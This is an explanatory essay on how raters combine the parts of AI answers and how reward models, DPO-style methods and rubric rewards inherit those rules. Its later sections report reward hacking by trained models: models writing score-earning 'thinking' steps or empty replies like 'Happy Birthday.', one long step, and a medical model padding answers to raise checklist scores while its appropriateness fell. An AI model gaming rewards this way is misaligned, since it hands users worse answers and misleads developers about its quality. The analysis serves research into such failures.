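When one option contains everything in the other, people can ignore what the two share. Responses A and B from the earlier example differ only in B's mildly useful aside, so a rater who sees both only has to decide whether the aside is worth having. If it is, the rater picks B, as someone who adds up the value of each part would. A rater who sees B alone can't compare it with A, so the aside can lower the overall impression.

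Weaver and Garcia found that mid-tier publications hurt a candidate for an academic job when law professors judged the candidate alone, but helped the same candidate in a comparison. In another of their studies, joint evaluations rose and separate ones fell roughly linearly with each extra piece of mildly good information. Averaging doesn't quite explain the separate evaluations, because it predicts that each drop will be smaller than the last.

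Pairs of AI answers rarely overlap so neatly. Two answers may make similar points in different words and a different order, so a rater can't simply ignore the parts they share. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much people add when they compare AI answers. People also don't always add when they compare. Rosnow's participants saw two sets of incomes together and still favored the higher mean when the incomes belonged to members of a group.

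A comparison can also change what raters notice. Someone who reads one answer about visiting a museum may not realize that it leaves out the opening hours until another answer gives them. A rater who sees two answers give different dates for the same battle can tell that at least one is wrong. Completeness and correctness may count for more in comparisons, even though the rater combines the parts in the same way as when rating a single answer.

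This matters because most users read one answer at a time. Hsee argues that joint evaluation is often better for identifying the objectively better option, but that separate evaluation often better predicts how much people will enjoy what they get. In Hsee's example, a novelist asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book, although each reader will see only one. A rater who compares AI answers is in the critic's position. If raters add up the value of the parts when they compare answers, and users average it when they read one, preference data will favor asides that make users like the answer less. Users might still be better off with the asides, just as a household is better off with 31 intact pieces of dinnerware than with 24.

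### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of how format affects AI feedback, found that ratings and comparisons of the same answers often disagreed. Crowdworkers judged 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time. Thirteen people rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7, while another 13 compared the two answers in each pair and could declare a tie. The researchers pooled three people's judgments per item and checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison. The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of pairs.

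In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of pairs, partly because the researchers rounded the average ratings to whole numbers. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues checked how well a fourth person's comparison matched the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the ratings and the comparisons when scored the same way. Changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The format may still have had some effect, because the ratings and the comparisons each pooled three people, which should have reduced the noise.

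Bansal and colleagues then tried a third format, in which people saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the separate ratings in 58% of pairs. This format tests joint evaluation more directly because the scale stayed the same. But we can't tell how much of the 58% came from seeing the answers together without knowing how often a second round of separate ratings would have differed from the first.

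Annotators' explanations don't show a consistent change of rule. The paper's summary says people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare, yet in the example it discusses, the people comparing liked the denser answer and the people rating marked it down. If comparison made people add up useful content, winning answers should have been longer than losing ones, but both averaged 49.5 words. This is weak evidence against adding, because a small model's extra words may not have contained anything useful.

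The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a stronger model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who uses the same format to collect feedback and to evaluate the trained model could therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

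### Several translations on one screen

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent comparison of formats, in machine translation. It adapted the Error Span Annotation method described earlier so that annotators could see several translations of a document at once. Professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations by nine AI systems and one human on the same 0-to-100 scale, with one to four translations on the screen.

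| Translations on screen | Average score | Score of the weakest system | Errors marked per segment | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9 | 58.0 | 1.9 | 78 |
| 2 | 79.7 | 68.7 | 1.3 | 55 |
| 3 | 76.9 | 64.5 | 1.5 | 54 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 1.6 | 59 |

All ten translators scored higher when annotators saw two translations instead of one. The weakest system gained the most, 10.7 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. This suggests that annotators didn't judge mainly by contrast, which would have made the weakest system look worse next to a better one. Zouhar and colleagues did find a contrast effect, but being shown with a stronger translation lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average.

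Scores rose as the number of marked errors fell. Dividing the points lost by the errors marked gives about 14 points per error with one translation on the screen, and 16, 15 and 15 with two, three and four. Annotators seem to have marked fewer errors but penalized each one about as heavily as before. They may have missed some because they spent less time on each segment, and may also have accepted a doubtful phrase after seeing another translator use it. Either way, the change happened before the annotators combined the errors into a score.

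The rise in scores doesn't identify the combination rule, because scores would also rise if raters judged each translation by its worst flaw. The experiment doesn't test the less-is-better effect either, because no translation consists of another translation plus something extra. Zouhar and colleagues have published their data, so an analyst could compare the adding and worst-flaw rules for each number of translations shown on the screen.

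Researchers could run the insertion test described earlier on AI answers in three settings. Raters would use the same 0-to-100 scale to score an answer with and without a mildly useful aside when it is alone, next to the version that differs only in the aside, and next to a different answer to the same question. If the aside raised the score when the two versions were together but lowered it in the other two settings, raters would be adding only when they could ignore the shared text. They would still be doing a lot of averaging when they judged ordinary preference pairs.

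### Telling raters what to put first

Developers can also tell raters which qualities to prioritize. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe doing this for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. They told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

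Labelers who are told that one quality is "most important" can still combine the qualities in different ways. Suppose answer A scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for truthfulness, and answer B scores 7 and 8. A labeler who decides strictly by the top priority picks A when that priority is helpfulness and B when it is truthfulness. A labeler who gives the top priority 60% of the weight picks B in both cases, since B wins 7.4 to 7.0 even when helpfulness is the priority. A wins only if helpfulness gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

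The labelers' procedure also mixed separate and joint evaluation. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their alignment work, labelers saw four to nine responses to a prompt. They first gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered questions about particular faults, such as harmful advice. They then ranked the responses and were encouraged to use ties. The questions may have made those faults count for more in the ranking, as the error checklist in the study by Hosking and colleagues seems to have done.

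*Decoding Alignment* finds no stated priorities for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work. Nvidia's 2024 HelpSteer2 guidelines, described earlier, are more explicit but don't impose a strict order.

The 2026 guidelines for Contrastive ESA contain one strict rule, that a translation in the wrong language scores 0 regardless of its other qualities. Otherwise they describe levels of overall quality, such as text that is usable only after "substantial revision", and let annotators decide how several errors add up to a level. In a smaller experiment, Zouhar and colleagues compared the new guidelines, tutorial and scale with the old ones while showing one translation at a time. With the new versions, annotators marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. So instructions and form design can change how many errors annotators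 take into account, even without a rule for combining them.

A good experiment would have labelers judge the same pairs of answers under both of OpenAI's sets of priorities. The share of verdicts that changed would show how strictly labelers followed the order. The most useful pairs would have one answer that is slightly more helpful but much less truthful than the other, because when helpfulness comes first, only a labeler who follows the order almost literally would choose that answer.

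### Early and late flaws

None of the three basic rules cares where a flaw appears, but human memory might. The *peak-end rule*, which Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1993, says that people looking back on an experience rely most on its most intense moment and its last one. In its simplest form, the judgment is the mean of the two:

$$J = \frac{v_{\text{peak}} + v_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

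Response C has three excellent paragraphs worth 8 each and an error worth −6. If the excellent paragraphs count as the peak, C scores 8 when the error comes first and 1 when it comes last. Its sum, mean and worst part are the same in both cases.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. The peak and end correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, more strongly than the beginning or the least intense moment did. The length of the experience had almost no effect. That counts against the idea that people add up the moments, since a longer pleasant experience has a larger sum.

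Alaybek and colleagues found that the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did, so the peak-end effect doesn't count against averaging. The peak-end score and the average are hard to separate because they are usually correlated. For example, in an experience with five moments whose values are normally distributed and have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the correlation between the two is 0.91.

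These results may not apply to written answers, because raters can reread an answer on the screen, while people judge a past holiday or medical procedure only from memory. Length also seems to matter more for answers than for experiences, since PRISM participants rated longer responses higher. Raters probably rely more on memory when they judge a long conversation, where the early turns have scrolled out of sight.

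*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) offers some evidence of this. Workers rated each of a chatbot's turns and then the whole conversation. In a regression, later turns generally had more influence on the final score, which the paper interprets as a possible recency bias. But a late turn may deserve more weight, for example because it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier or finally solves the user's problem. Workers also rated the last turns shortly before the whole conversation, so a passing impression could have affected both ratings.

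In research on well-being, Back (2025) found that the influence of peaks and endings depended on whether the question asked for a global or a more specific judgment. Raters might therefore give the ending less weight when asked about correctness or completeness than when asked which answer is better overall.

No published experiment seems to have compared the effect of the same flaw at the beginning and at the end of a long AI answer. Lists would be the easiest answers to test, because their items can be reordered without changing the meaning. An error near the top could have a larger effect than one near the end, as the first adjectives did in Anderson's lists, particularly if it prompts raters to look for other errors or if they stop reading early.

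## What does a reward model learn under each rule?

Developers usually don't specify which combination rule a reward model should use. The standard reward model is a language model that takes the whole response as input. As Lambert describes it, a small final layer turns the network's internal summary of the text into one score. Because no step adds up scores for separate parts, the same aside can lower the score of an excellent answer and raise the score of a poor one.

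Sun and colleagues prove that a neural Bradley-Terry model can approximate any sufficiently smooth reward function, up to a constant, if it has enough comparisons. Their proof assumes that the network's summary of the text contains everything the true score depends on. When that summary consists of thousands of numbers, their upper bound on the error shrinks extremely slowly as comparisons are added. So a reward model can in principle learn any of the three rules, but whether it does depends on the data.

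### Comparisons that reveal the rule

In the earlier example, all three kinds of rater prefer A to D and B to C. A dataset of such pairs would fit every rule equally well. Adding and averaging also agree on every pair if all the responses have three equally weighted parts. They can disagree if the assistant later starts writing answers with six parts. Six parts worth 5 each have a higher sum than three parts worth 8 each (30 against 24) but a lower mean. The data don't determine which answer should score higher, so the result depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

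A few informative pairs may not be enough in practice. If the rules disagree on only 2% of a test set, a reward model that has learned the wrong rule loses at most two percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to overlook. Training the assistant with that reward model then makes high-scoring responses more common, including any that score highly only because the rule is wrong.

Pooling raters' votes makes it harder to tell which rule they use. An even split between A and B could come from raters who see no difference or from equal numbers of adders and averagers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify a hidden mixture of annotator types and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Ranking A, B and D would work well here because each type of rater orders them differently.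 An adder ranks them B > A > D, an averager A > B > D, and a worst-flaw rater A > D > B.

No single score can represent preferences that run in a cycle, like those of the rater described earlier who ignores small differences in correctness. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) looked for such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models, excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations without real cycles (p = 0.008). But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also pool many people and questions, which can create cycles even if every voter is consistent.

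### Hidden flaws look like small ones

A close vote can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters rarely notice. Xing represents both possibilities in one formula for the log-odds of a choice:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a fully attentive rater would see, $\beta$ is how much attention raters give that difference, and $\eta$ is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the first response. The votes provide information only about $\ell$, so a reward model trained on them can't distinguish raters who forgave a false claim because the rest was excellent from raters who never noticed it. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help.

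Uneven attention can make a reward model misrank responses even when the majority picks the better response in every pair. Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

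Preference datasets seldom compare the same response several times, so this exact reversal would be rare. A related distortion is more likely, because raters agree about conspicuous differences, such as a messy layout, but disagree about less visible ones, such as a subtle mistake in a proof. A reward model trained on their choices would learn a large penalty for the messy layout and a small one for the mistake, whichever combination rule the raters use.

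Xing suggests recording how long raters take to choose. In an experiment where 25 people judged the angles of bars, their choices showed which bar was closer to the target but almost nothing about how much closer. Response times gave some information about the gap, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times may help less with AI answers, because a rater who misses a false claim has no reason to hesitate over it.

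### One fixed score per part

Some methods score parts separately and add up the scores. This causes trouble if a part's score can't depend on the rest of the response. Take a rater who averages. This rater prefers (8, 8) to (8, 8, 3), because the aside lowers the mean from 8 to 6.33. But the same rater prefers (−6, 3) to (−6), because there the aside raises the mean from −6 to −1.5. If $u(v)$ is the score for a part worth $v$, the two choices require

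$$2u(8) > 2u(8) + u(3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u(-6) + u(3) > u(-6)$$

The first is true only if $u(3)$ is negative, and the second only if it is positive.

Training on these choices would produce a compromise, without any error message. Suppose the means are the rater's Bradley-Terry scores, so the rater chooses the version without the aside 84% of the time for the strong answer and the version with it 99% of the time for the weak answer. If the two pairs are equally common, the best fit is $u(3) = 0.30$, which predicts that the rater will choose the version with the aside 57% of the time in both cases. An assistant trained on that score would add mild asides to strong answers, against the rater's wishes. If more than 59% of the pairs involved the strong answer, $u(3)$ would be negative, and the assistant would learn to leave the aside out of weak answers too.

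The contradiction disappears if a part's score can depend on the text before it. Each part can then score whatever it adds to or takes away from the judgment so far:

| Rule | First part, worth 8 | Second part, worth 8 | Aside, worth 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| Averaging | 8 | 0 | −1.67 | 6.33 |
| Worst flaw | 8 | 0 | −5 | 3 |

If each part's score can depend on its context, the sum of those scores can represent any of the rules. A method that adds scores in its training formula therefore doesn't necessarily assume that raters combine the parts by adding.

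*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a reward model with a fixed additive form can generalize to new cases from relatively few comparisons if the true reward is a weighted sum of known properties. A flexible network needs more comparisons because the data must rule out more possible reward functions.

### What each kind of rater would teach an assistant

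Suppose a reward model has learned a rater's rule perfectly. Developers train the assistant to earn a high reward but penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. Raheja and Pochhi give the ideal result:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. If the assistant was equally likely to write A or B at first and $\beta$ is 1, training changes how often it picks B, the version with the aside:

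| Rater | Reward for A | Reward for B | Share of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | 16 | 19 | 95% |
| Averages | 8 | 6.33 | 16% |
| Judges by the worst part | 8 | 3 | 0.7% |

A rater who adds up the values of a response's parts would push the assistant toward padding. Even a slightly useful paragraph raises the reward, so the assistant should keep writing until more text adds no value or the penalty outweighs what it adds.

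An averaging rater would push the assistant to leave out material that is useful but not as good as the rest. For example, a clear explanation of how to take a medicine might lose its reminder about storage. An averager with a neutral initial impression still rewards several excellent paragraphs over one, so the answer wouldn't necessarily shrink to one paragraph. Averaging also creates an incentive to surround errors with good material. If the assistant can't find the mistake in C, adding a fourth excellent paragraph raises the mean from 4.5 to 5.2.

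A worst-flaw rater would encourage caution. Suppose a detailed paragraph is worth 8 but has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, which makes it worth −6. A vague paragraph is always worth 4. Detailed paragraphs are worth 7.3 on average, so adders and averagers favor them at any length. A worst-flaw rater's expected judgment falls as the answer gets longer:

| Number of paragraphs | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
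|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detailed | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| All vague | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The assistant would do best with one detailed paragraph. If the task required seven or more, it would do better to be vague.

These predictions apply to segments. With a fixed list of attributes, the assistant can't add or omit parts, so adding and averaging rank responses the same way. A worst-flaw rule over attributes would reward the assistant for improving its weakest attribute. It wouldn't reward blandness, because a safe but useless answer scores badly on helpfulness.

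### How well the predictions hold up

The evidence is strongest for padding, though the cause is uncertain. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a preference-trained model to choose the better and worse of its own responses. The better ones were 1,031 characters longer on average, but 21 characters shorter once a length penalty was added. The paper attributes the bias to human labels that favor verbose answers. Raters may favor long answers because they add up the useful content, but they may also treat length as a sign of thoroughness, as the PRISM ratings suggested. Raters who average the parts but give a lot of weight to an initial impression would also rate longer answers higher if the extra material were good.

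The closest direct comparison of rules comes from mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. They compared using the sum of the step scores as the reward with using the lowest one. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates because the language model learned to write preliminary "thinking" steps, which earned high scores, without solving the problem. After 80 updates, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. The version trained on the lowest score reached 49.3.

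The sum seems to have rewarded steps that were easy to score well on, much as a rater who adds up the parts would reward padding. But the lowest-score version also failed eventually. After about 270 updates it began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Such answers contain no mathematical mistakes, so they fit the prediction that a worst-flaw rule rewards avoiding risk. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the reward model's design, because it scores each step without any information that the response ends there. A mean would have the same weakness, since a response made up of one harmless, high-scoring line also has a high average. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the worst-flaw rule. The experiment also collected no overall verdicts from humans.

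The prediction that raters who average would lead assistants to omit useful content is only an inference. No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant on the choices of raters known to average. Refusals also do poorly on LMArena, which suggests that raters don't always prefer cautious responses.

### Sums and means over tokens

Sums and means also appear in the formulas of some popular training methods, where they mean something different. *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. As Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, explain, DPO calculates a reward from the assistant's own probabilities. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

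$$r_{\text{DPO}}(y) = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the current model's probability for token $t$, given the question and the earlier tokens, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is the original model's. The constant depends only on the question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, drops the original model and divides by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

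$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

It also requires the preferred answer to win by a set margin.

Under DPO, small changes to each token's probability accumulate over a long answer. If training makes every token 1% more probable, the summed log-probability rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 5 for a 500-token one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes DPO's reliance on length to this accumulation, and *SteadyThought* (2026) makes the same criticism. The technical report *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a model trained with a rule that keeps DPO's comparison with the original model but averages over tokens instead of summing.

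Meng and colleagues report that SimPO produces longer and worse text without the division by length. DPO doesn't always make answers longer. Answers from their version of Llama 3 averaged 1,899 characters before this training, 1,837 with DPO and 1,825 with SimPO. DPO compares each token's probability with the original model's, so a long answer doesn't start with a lower reward merely because it has more tokens. In SimPO without the division, it does, so training has to raise the probability of a longer preferred answer a great deal before its reward exceeds the rejected answer's.

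Neither formula describes how the rater combined the parts of the answer. A wrong date may take up 3 of an answer's 300 tokens, but dividing by 300 doesn't mean the rater gave it 1% of the weight. Each token's term depends on the text before it, so DPO's sum can represent an averager or a worst-flaw rater, as the context-dependent scores in the table did. SimPO's mean doesn't turn an adder's preferences into an averager's. If raters choose B over A because they value the aside, SimPO makes answers like B more probable.

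### Spreading one verdict over many segments

A rater who picks one answer doesn't say which sentence decided it. Working out which parts deserve credit or blame is called *credit assignment*. The simplest approach gives the whole response one reward and uses it to adjust the probability of every token. If an answer wins despite a wrong date, training makes the wrong date more probable too. Over many examples, answers with such errors should lose more often than they win, but learning this takes a lot of data.

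Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, start a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict and give each segment its own reward. Their method learns these rewards from ordinary comparisons by assuming that a response's score is the mean of its segment rewards. They chose the mean after looking at their data and say that other datasets may need a different function.

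Yin and colleagues then train the assistant to maximize the *sum* of those rewards. Adding 5 to every segment reward would leave the differences between means unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine where zero is, but the sum depends heavily on it. With segment rewards of 8, 8 and 3, adding the aside raises the sum from 16 to 19. If all the rewards were 6 points lower, adding it would reduce the sum from 4 to 1. They subtract the typical reward for each position in a response, which makes below-average segments count against the response. They introduced this step to keep training stable, but it also affects whether the assistant learns to pad.

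In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learned token rewards from the same data under four rules: a sum, a mean, a soft minimum and a soft maximum. They then trained models to summarize news. On one dataset, the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries scored 33.62 with the mean, 33.57 with the soft minimum, 33.27 with the sum and 32.50 with the soft maximum. An automatic metric supplied the preferences, so the results don't show which rule people use.

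The soft minimum also gave the worst token little extra weight. Yang and colleagues kept token rewards between 0 and 1 and used a smoothing setting of 2, which is large for that range. In a 50-token summary whose tokens all score 1, changing one token to 0 lowers the mean by 0.020 and the soft minimum by only 0.026 before scaling. Their soft minimum was close to a mean with a length penalty, which probably explains why it and the mean performed similarly.

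Cheng and colleagues' rules assign credit very differently. Suppose a solution has steps worth 8, 8, −6 and 8. The usual method credits each step with its own reward and all later ones, while theirs uses the lowest reward still to come and gives no credit after the worst step:

| Step | 8 | 8 | −6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit under the sum | 18 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Credit under the lowest reward | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 |

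The sum gives even the wrong step positive credit because a good step follows it. In practice, training subtracts a baseline taken from other answers to the same question, so a credit of 2 may still count as poor. One version of this baseline penalized solutions with many steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single, extremely long step.

### Changing the assumed rater

Two proposals from 2026 change the model of the rater instead of the way training combines the parts. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) multiply the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a *rationality* parameter, $\beta$, which represents how reliably a choice reflects the rater's real preference. Researchers normally use one value of $\beta$ for every choice. Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely each choice is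 to reflect a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and lower $\beta$ when the answer is "very likely", so that the choice has less influence on the reward model.

One test of this used questions with known answers and simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed $\beta$ lowered this to about 1.8%, while training with a variable $\beta$ raised it to 67.6%.

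A minority of labels can determine which answer scores higher because, when the two answers' scores are equal, each label changes them in proportion to its $\beta$. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, the unbiased answer scores higher if the unbiased label's $\beta$ is more than three times as large. The method therefore depends on how accurately the judge detects bias. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

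*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge a response by how far it falls short of what the model could have done. On its own, this does not change comparisons of finished answers to the same question, because the best possible answer is the same for both and cancels out. *TIS-DPO* (2024) derives a similar equivalence between regret and a reward that sums over tokens. Kim and colleagues' method, RePO, differs from DPO because it also accounts for how the model that wrote the response was likely to continue from each point.

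RePO did better than DPO on most tests. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 36.6%, against 23.9% for DPO. KTO, a method that uses a lopsided loss inspired by people's aversion to losses, scored 34.7%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark KTO beat RePO, by 30.4% to 27.1%. (KTO's loss treats good and bad *responses* differently, so it doesn't give extra weight to a bad part within a response.)

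These results support RePO as a training method more than as a theory of human judgment. Language models generated the responses for a synthetic preference dataset, and other language models judged the results. Kim and colleagues also trained on correct solutions with the endings cut off, labeled as worse than the complete ones. This raised DPO's score on a set of school math problems from 72.6% to 77.7% but barely changed RePO's, which was already above 80%. They think people typically dislike unfinished reasoning, but didn't test whether raters do.

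### Copy the rater's rule or correct it?

Developers who discover that raters average the quality of a response's parts could train the assistant to satisfy those raters, or they could decide that useful asides shouldn't lower a score. The argument for following the raters is that their choices are the evidence of what people want, and replacing their rule imposes a different standard. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but they defend it for biases that psychologists have studied for decades.

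That defense is strongest when there is a right answer, as with the gambler's fallacy, which is a mistake about probability. A rater who averages may not be making a mistake, since averaging can be a sensible way to judge how far to trust an author.

One reason to correct a verdict is that it may not reflect what the rater would want after more thought. Separate and joint evaluations can also conflict, as they did for Hsee's dinner sets, and a developer can't copy both. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the related point that when people are torn between rules, the single rule that best imitates their forced choices discards the information about where they were undecided.

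I think developers have a better case for correcting what raters notice than for correcting how they combine it. If a rater misses an invented citation, pointing it out lets the rater apply the same rule to better information. Changing the rule needs more evidence. A developer could show averagers the answer they marked down for its aside and ask whether, as users, they would delete the aside. If they would keep it, that is a reason to stop penalizing it. If they would delete it, a developer who still rewards the aside should say that this is the company's preference, not the raters'.

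## What happens when a model is trained on a sum of criteria?

A reward model learns a combination rule from raters' choices, but developers can also write one themselves. They give a language model, the *judge*, a checklist of criteria for each question. A formula, usually a weighted sum, then combines the judge's verdicts into a single training score, the *rubric reward*. This lets developers train on medical advice, essays and other answers that no program can check. In medicine, a model trained on such a sum scored higher on checklists while its answers got worse.

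### The usual formula

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall counted for 0.9.

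This reward ranks answers as a sum does, despite resembling the averaging rule, because every answer to a question is scored against the same checklist. A mildly useful aside would lower an averaging rater's judgment, but it does not lower this reward, and it raises the reward if it meets a criterion.

Suppose a question about chest pain has one essential criterion (telling the user to call an ambulance), three important ones and four optional ones. An answer that only says to call an ambulance scores 0.23, while one that leaves this out but meets every other criterion scores 0.77.

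Most of these projects train with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable. In a group with the two answers above, it would favor the one that leaves out the ambulance.

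### A higher score and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each. It then tested the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using two scores. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind of checklist as in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that practicing physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

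Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. The larger Qwen3-8B had a similar drop, from 62.5 to 29.5.

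An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did this scoring. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Scores from other AI judges also fell, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6-luna's score for the model's appropriateness fell from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after it, while the score from a judge in the same family as the one used in training fell from 78.0 to 69.8.

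Judges also compared pairs of answers without a checklist. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answer 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 94% of the time. The decline therefore also appears without the physicians' criteria, though no physician compared the answers.

### Why the cheapest criteria are the best target

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$, and let $w_i$ be that criterion's weight. The expected reward is then $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$, so raising $p_i$ by one percentage point always adds the same amount, proportional to $w_i$, regardless of how hard the criterion is or whether the answer meets any of the others.

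The model can already write a reminder to drink fluids, and only has to do it more often. Deciding how urgently a patient needs care is much harder, because it takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks. If both criteria have the same weight, the reminder is the easier way to raise the reward. This argument is about what the reward favors, and doesn't prove that training will make the model add reminders more often.

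The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
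| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

(ProRubric is the researchers' own design, explained in the next part.) Under the sum, an answer that lost its key advice but gained the name of one item would score about 6 points higher. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term *vacuous credit* for a similar problem, in which a generic statement earns the same credit as the specific action a criterion requires.

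Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming an item, but it did not increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. This is probably because many groups had already failed in the untrained model's answers, so those answers had little credit to lose.

### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go next. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria. With $W_k$ for the total weight of group $G_k$, the reward is

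$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

A language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, which names a mistake that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

If the model meets each criterion independently, raising $p_i$ now adds

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

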